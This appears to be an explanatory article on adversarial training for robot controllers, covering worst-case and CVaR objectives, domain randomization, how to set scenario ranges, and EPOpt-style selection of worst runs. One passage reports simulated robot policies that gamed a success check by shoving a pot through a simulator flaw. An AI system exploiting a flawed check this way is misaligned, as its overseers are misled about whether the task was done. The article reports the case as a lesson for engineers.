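# Adversarial training in robot control: choosing worst cases and testing the robustness gained

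## Why robots are trained against worst cases

Adversarial training in robot control prepares a robot's controller by exposing it, usually in simulation, to the conditions it may meet that most degrade its performance. A walking robot might practise on the slipperiest floor its designers expect, while carrying the heaviest load and being shoved mid-stride. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Its central idea, planning against an opponent, comes from game theory and control theory.

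### Policies, simulators and returns

The part of the robot that learns is the policy, a function that maps what the robot senses (joint angles, camera images, the force on its fingers) to what it does next, such as the torque at each motor. In current work, this function is nearly always a neural network.

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and a robot can break when it falls, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings move from one fraction of a second to the next. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. At each step the simulator also computes a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing, which might go up for moving forward and down for wasting energy. The return is the total reward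 a policy collects in one run of the task.

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the robot, a rule for the chance of each next state, and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A scenario, written $\xi$, is one complete setting of the conditions the robot may meet, such as its load, the friction of the floor, the error in its sensors and the pushes it receives. The expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $\xi$ is

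$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events within the run. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value.

Policies have to compromise between scenarios because real robots rarely sense the whole state. If a policy could read the floor's friction from a sensor, it could stride on dry concrete and shuffle on ice. Without that reading, it has to use one gait for both or infer the friction from how its feet slip.

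### The simulation-to-reality gap

No simulator matches the physical robot exactly. The differences that make a policy perform worse on the robot than in simulation are called the simulation-to-reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues trace them to many small sources. Simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend, and reduce contact between surfaces to simple springs and point contacts. They seldom model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a motor may produce less torque on the robot than it did in simulation.

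In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five controllers, unchanged, on the same 45 table-top tasks in a simulator and on a cheap physical arm. All five did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy dropped a single object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated runs but only three out of nine real ones. Hickok attributes the poor bin scores largely to the real bin being far lighter than the simulated one, so that it slid when the arm touched it.

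The five controllers ranked in the same order on the real robot as in simulation, which gives some support for using a simulator to choose between policies. But the order can change. In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested an existing policy, FORGE, that pushed a peg into a hole in 79 of 80 simulated runs but only 3 of 24 real ones. Their own policy succeeded in 48 of 80 simulated runs and 11 of 22 real ones. The trials were few, and Wang and colleagues had moved a competitor's method to an arm it was not built for, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but FORGE's near-perfect score in simulation clearly did not carry over to the robot.

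Training can also widen the gap between simulation and reality, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained policies to lift a can and set it down beside a pot. In some runs, the simulated robot shoved the pot next to the can instead. This counted as success because the check covered only the objects' final positions, and the shove worked because the simulated pot moved unrealistically far on impact. When the physical robot hit the pot the same way, the pot moved much less, and the attempt often failed.

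### Average, worst case and the middle ground

The remedy is to train on many scenarios instead of one. The designer defines a scenario set, $\Xi$, containing every scenario the policy must handle (known in the technical literature as the uncertainty set). A policy can earn a different return in each scenario, so the designer has to summarize these returns as a single number that training can increase.

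The most common choice is the average return,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

where $p$ gives the frequency of each scenario. The worst-case objective, also called minimax or max-min, looks only at the scenario where the policy does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J(\pi,\xi).$$

Between them lies conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure borrowed from finance. It is the average return over a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ of scenarios, such as the worst tenth:

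$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\ \big|\ J(\pi,\xi)\le q_{\alpha}(\pi)\big],$$

with $q_\alpha(\pi)$ the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ for that policy.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A delivery robot faces five equally likely scenarios, and a designer can choose from three policies.

| | Dry floor | Carpet | Light load | Heavy load | Wet floor | Average | Worst | Mean of worst two |
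|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 | **76** | 10 | 45 |
| Policy B | 75 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 69 | **60** | 62.5 |
| Policy C | 80 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 55 | 73 | 55 | **65** |

Policy A has the best average but almost completely fails on a wet floor. Policy B has the best worst case but gives up 25 points on a dry floor. Policy C has the best CVaR at $\alpha=0.4$, which is the mean of the worst two of the five scenarios.

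The right answer depends on whether the designer knows how often each scenario occurs, since the average depends on those frequencies. If wet floors occur more than a quarter of the time and the other four scenarios remain equally likely, C beats A on the average too. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) object to the average for this reason. It assumes a known distribution over conditions, and many policies trained on that distribution are likely to fail under other conditions.

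Training against the worst case doesn't require knowing how often each scenario occurs, only the limits of the set of scenarios, but the result depends heavily on those limits. Adding a sixth scenario in which the motors seize and every policy earns zero would make the three policies tie, so the objective would give no basis for choosing among them.

CVaR reduces this dependence but adds another number to choose, $\alpha$. In the example, B is best for any $\alpha$ below 0.3, C between 0.3 and 0.85, and A above that. The mathematics does not determine $\alpha$, so the designer must choose it according to how much ordinary performance they would trade for protection.

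CVaR also has a second form that explains its place in adversarial training. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use it for single runs, and the same algebra works for scenarios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\pi)=\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[w(\xi)\,J(\pi,\xi)\big],\qquad 0\le w(\xi)\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[w(\xi)]=1.$$

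An adversary is the procedure that picks harmful conditions. Here it changes how often each scenario occurs, but it cannot multiply any scenario's frequency by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.4$ the cap is 2.5, so a scenario with a chance of one in five can rise to one in two. Against policy C the adversary puts half the weight on the wet floor and half on one of the scenarios worth 75, and the result is 65 again. At $\alpha=1$ the adversary can change nothing, so the result is the plain average. At $\alpha=0.2$ it can put all the weight on the wet floor, the worst case. The cap is an example of a perturbation budget, a limit on how large, fast or frequent an adversary's changes may be.

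### Domain randomization, the usual alternative

Domain randomization means training on scenarios drawn at random from the scenario set, without searching for bad ones. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library of robust training methods, does this by drawing new simulator settings from fixed ranges at the start of every run. *SHOES* (2026) calls the technique a standard recipe for legged robots, and Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to several of the field's best-known results, including dexterous robot hands and champion-level racing drones. To be worth using, adversarial training has to offer an advantage over domain randomization. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), for instance, uses domain randomization as the non-adversarial reference.

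As Foffano and colleagues point out, domain randomization maximizes the average over the set, so in the delivery example it would favour policy A. Random draws also find rare combinations slowly. If a robot falls only when its load, floor and sensor delay are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, and the three are drawn independently, about one draw in a thousand will produce a fall. An adversary can search for such combinations.

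The width of the randomization ranges also matters. The humanoid study *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths and reports an error in forward speed of 0.20 metres per second with the middle setting, 0.27 with wide ranges and 0.35 with narrow ones. Very wide ranges tend to make a policy cautious and reduce its nominal performance, meaning how well it does when nothing disturbs it. Randomization also covers only what the designer thought to vary. Deng and colleagues randomized clutter, lighting, backgrounds, table heights and instructions, but not the physics of contact, which their policies exploited in the trick with the pot. An adversary limited to the same list could not have varied contact physics either.

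### Two practices under one name

"Adversarial training" has two meanings in robotics, and results for one say little about the other.

In computer vision the adversary alters the input to a perception network. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, study networks such as one that looks at a camera image and predicts the curvature of the road ahead. A change of at most 4% in each pixel, which a person would barely notice, is enough to fool most vision networks of realistic size. Training against such changes solves

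$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $\delta_i$ is the alteration, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the alteration's size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. Finding the exact worst $\delta_i$ takes too long for networks of useful size, so in practice the training program computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, then changes the pixels that way in one or a few steps.

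In the other practice the adversary disturbs a simulated robot, for example by pulling at its feet. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(s_t),\quad d_t\sim\nu(s_t),\quad \|d_t\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary and $d_t$ the disturbance it applies at step $t$. The "max" and "min" change places only because a return is something to raise and a loss something to lower.

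The deeper difference is that a disturbance to a robot can take time to have an effect. An altered image has one correct answer, so the training program can measure the resulting error immediately. A tug at a robot's foot may do nothing for half a second and then bring the robot down, so the adversary has to learn when to pull, often through its own reinforcement learning. The adversary in simulation also represents bad luck and, above all, the simulator's own errors, whereas in vision it usually represents an attacker. Pinto and colleagues give friction as an example. A floor with more friction than the simulator assumed acts on the robot like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands such forces should therefore also withstand the wrong friction, though this argument applies only to errors that some force within the adversary's budget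 could imitate.

### From differential games to deep learning

The idea of designing for the worst case is much older than learned robot controllers. Bașar (2004), in *Games, Decisions, and Control*, dates both control theory and differential games, the mathematics of opponents who act continuously in time, to about 1954. By the 1960s engineers were designing "minimax controllers" for the worst disturbance, as if nature were playing against them. This work led to H-infinity control, which limits how much error any disturbance can cause. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) distinguishes this kind of control theory, which concerns whether a system stays stable, from robust reinforcement learning, which concerns the return a policy still earns.

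*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, conference paper 2000, journal version 2005) brought the game into trial-and-error learning. An "actor" learned to swing a pendulum upright while a "disturber" learned to prevent it. The disturber's force had no fixed limit, but each push added a constant times its squared size to the total the disturber was trying to lower, which discouraged wasteful pushes. The robust controller and an ordinary one both learned on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the mass was raised to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still got the pendulum up, but the ordinary one failed. On the original pendulum, the ordinary controller needed fewer swings, an early sign that robustness can reduce nominal performance. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) then turned to a simulated five-link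 walking robot, which kept walking under unknown disturbances that defeated standard controllers.

The deep-learning versions date from 2016, when EPOpt trained neural-network policies on the worst of a batch of sampled scenarios. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which uses a second network as the adversary. The methods are still in use. *RobustRLlib*, for example, includes the 2017 algorithm, rebuilt on a newer training procedure, alongside domain randomization.

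## Setting the range of scenarios a robot should expect

The first decision in adversarial training is what the adversary may change, and the second is by how much.

### Where a change can enter

*RobustRLlib* sorts changes into six groups by where they enter the loop that runs from the robot's sensors through the policy to its motors and back. The examples below come from its simulated tests.

| Entry point | What changes | Example |
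|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the robot and its surroundings respond to a command | A humanoid trained at friction coefficients of 0.2 to 1.1 walks on a floor at 0.1 |
| Observations | What the policy reads from its sensors | Noise in every reading of an arm that pushes an object |
| Actions | The command that reaches the motors | Torque noise equal to 20% of a humanoid's motor limits |
| Reward or cost | The feedback the policy learns from | Noise in a hopping robot's reward during training |
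| Timing | When readings arrive or commands take effect | A humanoid's commands take effect 80 milliseconds late |
| Look or meaning of the scene | What things look like, or where the goal is | A blurred camera image, or a goal that moves 25 cm |

Noise in the reward does harm only while the policy is learning, because a finished policy doesn't normally use its reward. The same is true of noise in the cost, a separate measure of unsafe behavior such as driving a joint towards its limit. If the measured cost is too low during training, the robot can learn motions that strain its joints.

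The adversary's entry points can overlap. Moving a goal changes the camera image, but it may also change the physics of reaching the goal and the reward for doing so. Whether the adversary may use several entry points at once matters more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a four-legged robot's walking policy through the operator's speed commands, the robot's estimate of its own tilt, and small forces on its feet. Within the limits they set, no single entry point was enough to make the simulated robot fall, but any two together were. In *RobustRLlib*'s 2026 tests, combined changes also did more damage than any one of their parts. A designer who checks entry points one at a time can miss such failures.

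### Four ways to limit the adversary

The simplest perturbation budget is a limit on size, but even that must be defined carefully. If an adversary may push with up to 100 N along each of two axes, a diagonal push can reach 141 N. Limiting the magnitude of the combined force to 100 N prevents this.

The size of a force also means little without its duration. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with random shoves of 130 to 220 N that lasted 0.06 seconds. The hardest of these shoves delivers a momentum of 13.2 N·s, while a force a tenth as large delivers 22 N·s if it lasts one second.

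A second kind of budget therefore limits how many steps the adversary may act on. One of *RobustRLlib*'s tests pushes a hopping robot with a force of 60 N for 12 of every 250 steps (just under 5% of the time), leaving it time to recover.

A third limits how fast disturbances can change. Shi and colleagues found that, without such a limit, learned adversaries tend to flip between their extremes, whereas recorded sensor errors drift and seldom change sign. They let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a full reversal takes at least 0.4 seconds.

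The last choice is whether a condition stays fixed for a whole run or may vary within it. Suppose $J(\pi,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T)$ is the return when the conditions at step $t$ are $\xi_t$. Then

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi,\dots,\xi)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_T),$$

because an adversary that may vary the conditions can also leave them alone. The gap can be large. With two possible loads and 1,000 steps, there are two fixed scenarios but $2^{1000}$ varying ones. A policy can also work out a fixed load from its first few steps and adjust, which it can't do if the load keeps jumping. A parcel doesn't change weight mid-stride, so letting the adversary change it at every step trains the robot for something that never happens. Floor friction can change from one step to the next, and for that the larger set makes sense. Some conditions lie in between: *RobustRLlib* also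 has a test in which the motors weaken gradually to 80% of their strength over 1,000 steps.

### Can a force stand in for a wrong model?

Pinto and colleagues extend their friction argument to modelling errors in general. If they are right, a single limit on force could replace a long list of physical parameters. A cart on a level track is enough to test the claim.

Suppose the simulator gives the cart a mass $m$ of 10 kg, but the real cart has an extra mass $\Delta m$ of 1 kg. The motor pushes with force $u$, the cart accelerates at $a$, and friction is negligible for now. Then

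$$(m+\Delta m)\,a=u\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\,a=u-\Delta m\,a .$$

The real cart moves exactly as the simulated one would if a force of $\Delta m\,a$ pulled it back. At an acceleration of 3 m/s², this force is 3 N.

Now suppose that the mass is right but the friction coefficient $\mu$ is too low by $\Delta\mu$. Friction presses against the direction of motion with a force of $\mu m g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s², so the missing force is

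$$d=-\Delta\mu\, m\, g\,\operatorname{sign}(v),$$

with $v$ the velocity. An error of 0.1 is worth 9.8 N.

With a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the motor carries out an old command while the simulator assumes the new one:

$$m\,a=u(t-\tau)=u(t)+\big[u(t-\tau)-u(t)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the equivalent force. This force reaches 80 N when a 40 N motor switches from full forward to full reverse. If commands can change by at most 200 N per second and the delay is 20 milliseconds, the force never exceeds 4 N.

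Although the algebra works for all three errors, an adversary with a fixed force limit is a poor substitute for some of them. A 10 N limit covers the friction error, but it also lets the adversary push the cart forward, which friction with a stationary floor never does, so the policy prepares for more than it needs to. For the abrupt reversal, the limit would have to be 80 N, twice what the motor can produce, and an adversary that strong could stop the cart from making any progress. The real delay produces that force for only 20 milliseconds, which changes the cart's speed by 0.16 m/s, so it is much better to simulate the delay itself.

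The same derivation works for a whole robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* writes the simulator's equation of motion with an added error torque:

$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{motor}}+\tau_{\text{error}},\qquad \tau_{\text{error}}=\tilde\tau_{\text{motor}}-\tilde M\ddot q-\tilde C-\tilde G-\tilde\tau_{\text{contact}} .$$

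Here $q$ contains the joint positions and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. $M$ describes the robot's masses, $C$ the forces that come from its velocity, and $G$ gravity. Bars mark the simulator's values, and tildes mark the errors in them. The term $\tilde M\ddot q$ corresponds to $\Delta m\,a$ in the cart example.

The humanoid study then replaces nearly all of its parameter ranges with random forces and torques. At the start of each run, it draws a small neural network with random weights, which turns the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 N·m at each joint and forces of up to 80 N on the body. This is randomization, not adversarial training, because nothing searches for the worst torques. It does test whether forces can stand in for parameters nobody listed. In one test, the experimenters added springs to the simulated joints, which had not been part of any policy's training,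 and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. The policy trained with the state-dependent torques and forces reached 0.36 m/s. One trained with random forces that ignored the robot's state reached 0.06 m/s, and one trained on parameter ranges didn't move forward at all. That last policy was a weak baseline, since it reached only 0.42 m/s without the springs. Still, the ranking was the same when the physical robot crossed a soft gym mat.

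Even so, all three policies also trained with separate random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The 2018 Minitaur experiment had already shown that random shoves could not make up for a simulator with a poor motor model and no delay. Policies trained that way did well in simulation but badly on the robot. Policies trained with the same shoves, a better motor model and the measured delays did about equally well in both.

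A force also has to act in the right place. Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes their planar, one-legged hopper only at the foot, with a two-dimensional force. The hopper can move in six independent ways, three of them at its joints, so a force at the foot can't reproduce most combinations of joint errors.

Sensor errors are even harder to replace with pushes. A false tilt reading affects the robot's motion only through the motor commands, so some set of extra torques would have produced the same stumble. But training against pushes teaches the robot to correct its lean when it senses one, which doesn't help if the reading that should trigger the correction is false.

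A force adversary covers errors in mass, friction and motor strength, as well as wind and shoves, as long as its forces act in the right places and its force limit is high enough. It covers delay only if commands change slowly. Sensor errors, faulty rewards and changes to the scene must be introduced separately.

### How wide should the set be?

Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way in which a simulator and a robot might differ, so engineers should use a general disturbance instead. Shi and colleagues argue instead that a disturbance is informative only if the robot might plausibly meet it, so the limits should come from experience in the field. An engineer would learn nothing about ordinary use from applying 10,000 N to a 50 kg robot, a force about 20 times its weight.

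In practice the two sides overlap. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and Shi and colleagues use forces on the feet to represent stumbling and slipping. The two sides differ mostly over whether the limit should be a setting of the algorithm or a measurement. Measurement seems the better starting point, but a log contains only what has already happened. Shi and colleagues recorded tilt errors of almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and such errors grow on rough or slippery ground, so a limit taken from the indoor log alone would be too low for a robot that works outside.

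Training ranges vary widely. *RobustRLlib* has two combined tests modelled on the training ranges of earlier robots. One multiplies the masses of the robot's parts by factors of 0.81 to 1.17, and the other by factors of 0.03 to 32.

If the set is too narrow, the policy is unprepared for whatever lies just outside it. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) describes a legged robot that moved shakily after training with no variation at all, because its leg lengths, motor positions and centre of mass differed slightly from the simulated ones. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a policy only on pushes within 45° of the robot's forward-backward line, and sideways pushes then toppled it easily. In the more recent humanoid study, testing with ranges 10% wider than in training and with changes in ground friction cut the parameter-trained policy's success rate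 from 94.1% to 89.5%. The torque-trained policy's rate fell much less, from 99.7% to 98.4%.

A set that is too wide can make the policy cautious or even stop it from learning at all. The cart with the 40 N motor accelerates at 4 m/s² when nothing opposes it and at 2 m/s² against a steady 20 N. Against 40 N, no policy can start it moving, just as no policy can move the delivery robot when its motors seize. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), random pushes during training could make a two-legged robot's policies more robust, but they kept it from learning to jump, or to stop walking and stand. Randomization did less harm on Minitaur, where returns varied less from one test condition to another but were lower on average.

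*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that the four-legged Laikago robot walked successfully after training without randomized dynamics. This seems to contradict the 2022 result, in which the robot was shaky. The most likely explanation is that one simulator matched its robot better than the other. The necessary range of scenarios depends on how much error remains in the model, and engineers can measure much of that error.

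### Setting and revising ranges from measurements

In the Minitaur experiment, Tan and colleagues sensibly set wider ranges for the values they were less certain of. They had taken the robot apart and weighed it, so they varied its mass by only 20% either way. They had to estimate its rotational inertia from the shape of the parts, so they varied that by 50%. They took the range for floor friction from published values for rubber on carpet, and varied battery voltage from 14.0 to 16.8 volts to allow for the state of charge.

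Logs from a working robot can set the scale in the same way. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, *RobustRLlib* took a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians from hardware logs. It used these values as the second of four severity levels, so that its simulated tests would include conditions both milder and harsher than the real ones.

System identification goes further, adjusting the simulator until it reproduces the recorded motion of the real robot. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang a robot in the air and swing all its joints for 20 to 60 seconds, slowly at first and then faster. They then replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies with different physical settings, and an evolutionary search moves towards the settings whose joint positions best match the recording. For a robot with 12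 joints, the search must find 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

The test has to include the whole robot. On one machine, the inertia that best fitted a hip joint was about four times the bench figure for the motor and its electronics alone. A range of 50% either side of that figure would have excluded the fitted value.

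After this fitting, Bjelonic and colleagues stop randomizing the robot's own dynamics. They still vary the pushes, the ground friction and the terrain, none of which can be measured on a robot hanging in the air. Policies trained this way worked on their three main four-legged robots, and the group has used the approach on ten others. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for robot hands, similarly identifies the stiffness and damping of each arm and hand joint from recorded motion, but keeps wider random ranges for the mass and friction of the objects the hand picks up. These results partly answer Pinto and colleagues' objection that the list of parameters has no end, because they show that a short list can be enough for the robot's own joints.

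However, the wrong numbers can still match the recording well. If the 10 kg cart has a drag of 5 N for each m/s of speed, and its speed in m/s equals its acceleration in m/s² throughout the test, the motor force in newtons is always 15 times the acceleration. A model with a mass of 12 kg and a drag of 3 N per m/s then fits the data perfectly, but it predicts that the cart needs 6 N to hold a steady 2 m/s, when the real cart needs 10 N.

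Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, choose the test motion to prevent this. They split a 10-second motion into five parts and search for commands that make each parameter stand out in at least one part. The score depends on the share of a parameter's effect that the other parameters can't reproduce. With two parameters this share is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ measures how nearly parallel their effects are. In the cart's test $\rho^2$ is 1, so the share is zero. Accelerating from rest would reveal the mass, and cruising at constant speed would reveal the drag.

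The gains were large in simulation. A policy trained with the simulator's default settings fell in 22.35% of runs on a four-legged robot with different parameters, while a new policy trained after identification fell in 0.71%. Most of this reduction came from doing any identification at all, since identification from ordinary walking motions already cut falls to 2.59%. On a physical humanoid, identification reduced the error in predicting the robot's motion by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% using ordinary motions, and Shin and colleagues report only limited improvement in control. Identification was easier in simulation because some setting of the parameters matched the simulated robot exactly.

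Identification also leaves errors that the scenario set should cover. In the simulated test, the estimates of joint friction were still off by 11% of the range searched. It makes sense to shrink the adversary's range to about the size of the remaining error. The shape of the set matters too. The cart's data are consistent with either high mass and low drag or low mass and high drag. If a designer sets separate ranges of 8 to 12 kg for the mass and 3 to 7 for the drag, the adversary can pick 12 kg together with a drag of 7, a combination the data rule out.

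Ranges also go out of date. Bjelonic and colleagues note that wear and new firmware can make a robot differ slightly from its fitted model, so the measurements need repeating. EPOpt, the 2016 method, can update its distribution of scenarios during training with data from the system it will control.

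## Selecting the worst cases from sampled scenarios

Once the designer has fixed the scenario set, the training program must select which scenarios to use. It can't run them all, because four physical parameters with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, and the hardest ones change as the policy learns. Much of the later work addresses serious faults in the obvious rule, which is to train on the scenarios with the lowest returns.

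### Keeping the worst runs of a batch

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, apply the rule almost literally. Each update of the policy takes five steps:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from a probability distribution over the simulator's physical parameters.
2. Run the current policy once in each scenario and record the returns.
3. Find the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the runs.
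4. Discard every run above it.
5. Update the policy on the remaining runs alone.

After many such updates, the policy runs on the target robot, and the recorded motion is used to revise the distribution in step 1. Then the cycle repeats.

Take a batch of 100 runs with $\alpha=0.1$, and suppose the ten lowest returns are 400, 500, 600 and so on up to 1,300. Their mean, 850, is the batch's estimate of CVaR. The other 90 runs have no effect on the update, whether they earned 1,400 or 3,500. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard update direction as

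$$g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $R_i$ the return of run $i$, and $q$ the cut-off return. The inner sum is the change to the network's numbers $\theta$ that would make the actions of run $i$ more likely. With $q=1{,}300$, its multiplier is −900 for the worst run and 0 for the tenth worst, so the update only ever discourages actions.

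Instead of $q$, EPOpt subtracts a prediction fitted to the kept runs. If that prediction were their mean, the multipliers would range from −450 to +450, and the update would also encourage what the robot did in the least bad runs. When Rajeswaran and colleagues left out the subtraction, performance fell quickly.

EPOpt ranks runs rather than scenarios. The policy's actions are partly random during training, so a run can end up among the worst ten because the robot was heavy or because it made an unlucky move. Running each scenario ten times would separate the two causes but would require ten times as many runs.

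The main experiments used a simulated one-legged hopper with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Each update used 240 runs, and training lasted 200 updates. The final policies then faced a grid of parameter combinations:

| Trained on | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
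| Varied simulators, all runs kept | **3,224** | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half kept | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst fifth kept | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst tenth kept | 3,063 | **2,848** | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth kept | 2,889 | 2,633 | **1,662** |

Simply varying the simulator accounts for the whole improvement in the mean. Selecting the worst cases then more than doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by about 5%, which looks like a good trade. But keeping the worst half didn't help, and going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth raised the 5th percentile by 44 points while lowering the mean by 174.

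EPOpt revises its distribution over simulator parameters using Bayes' rule. If a torso mass of 5 makes the recorded motion four times as likely as a mass of 6 does, the probability of 5 relative to 6 quadruples. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on another simulated hopper, whose parameters were far from the starting distribution. Five runs on this target were enough for a policy that hopped without falling, and eleven for a good one. Learning on the target from scratch would have taken more than 20,000 runs. A physical robot would be harder to match than a simulated target. The method also needs many more samples as the number of parameters grows, and it works poorly if the starting distribution gives the true values almost no probability.

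### Why selecting from the start stalls learning

In these experiments, EPOpt kept every run for the first 100 updates and then began selecting the worst ones, because Rajeswaran and colleagues had found that selecting a small fraction from the start made learning unstable. An untrained hopper falls over in nearly every scenario. It should learn from the few runs in which it happens to hop, but selecting the worst runs discards these because their returns are high.

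Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can stop learning altogether. Suppose a robot scores zero whenever it fails to reach its goal, and it fails in 40% of runs. A batch of 100 contains about 40 zeros, so all ten kept runs score zero, the cut-off is zero, and every multiplier $R_i-q$ is zero. The policy doesn't change, and the next batch is no better. If a share $\beta$ of runs tie for the lowest return, with $\beta>\alpha$, the chance of escaping at any point in $n$ updates is at most

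$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For $N=100$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.4$ and 10,000 updates, that is less than one in 6,000. The proof needs exact ties, which are common when the reward is all-or-nothing. They are rare for the hopper, whose return depends on its speed, so its training starts badly but does not halt completely.

A maze experiment shows the same fault. The goal is worth 16 points, and the short route to it crosses a zone where, in one run out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The long route has a better CVaR, although its average score is lower. Standard CVaR training never found the long route because it learns only from the worst 5% of runs, and in those the agent had always either met the guard or failed to reach the goal.

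Greenberg and colleagues address this problem in two ways. Training starts with all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a sampler learns to draw hard conditions more often, such as mazes with a guard and a high toll. The batch then consists of runs under bad conditions rather than runs with bad decisions, so a run that takes the long route stands out as a success. The sampler requires a simulator in which the program can set the conditions.

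Researchers are still working on this problem. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) blends the cautious policy with one trained to maximize average return. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. Ten years after EPOpt, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists discarded runs and vanishing updates as the main weaknesses of the standard method.

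### Searching the physical parameters directly

EPOpt relies on random sampling to find bad scenarios. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, an algorithm that searches for them. M2TD3 builds on a common kind of reinforcement learning that trains two networks: the policy, and a value function that predicts the return from the current state and action. It gives the value function the physical parameters $\xi$ as a third input, so the program can compute how the predicted return would change on a slightly more slippery floor without running the simulator again.

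For a sample of $M$ recorded states, the predicted return is

$$\hat J(\theta,\xi)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q\big(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i),\xi\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value function. Each update moves the policy uphill and the parameters downhill:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\hat J,\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi-\eta_\xi\nabla_\xi\hat J,$$

with $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\xi$ setting the size of the steps.

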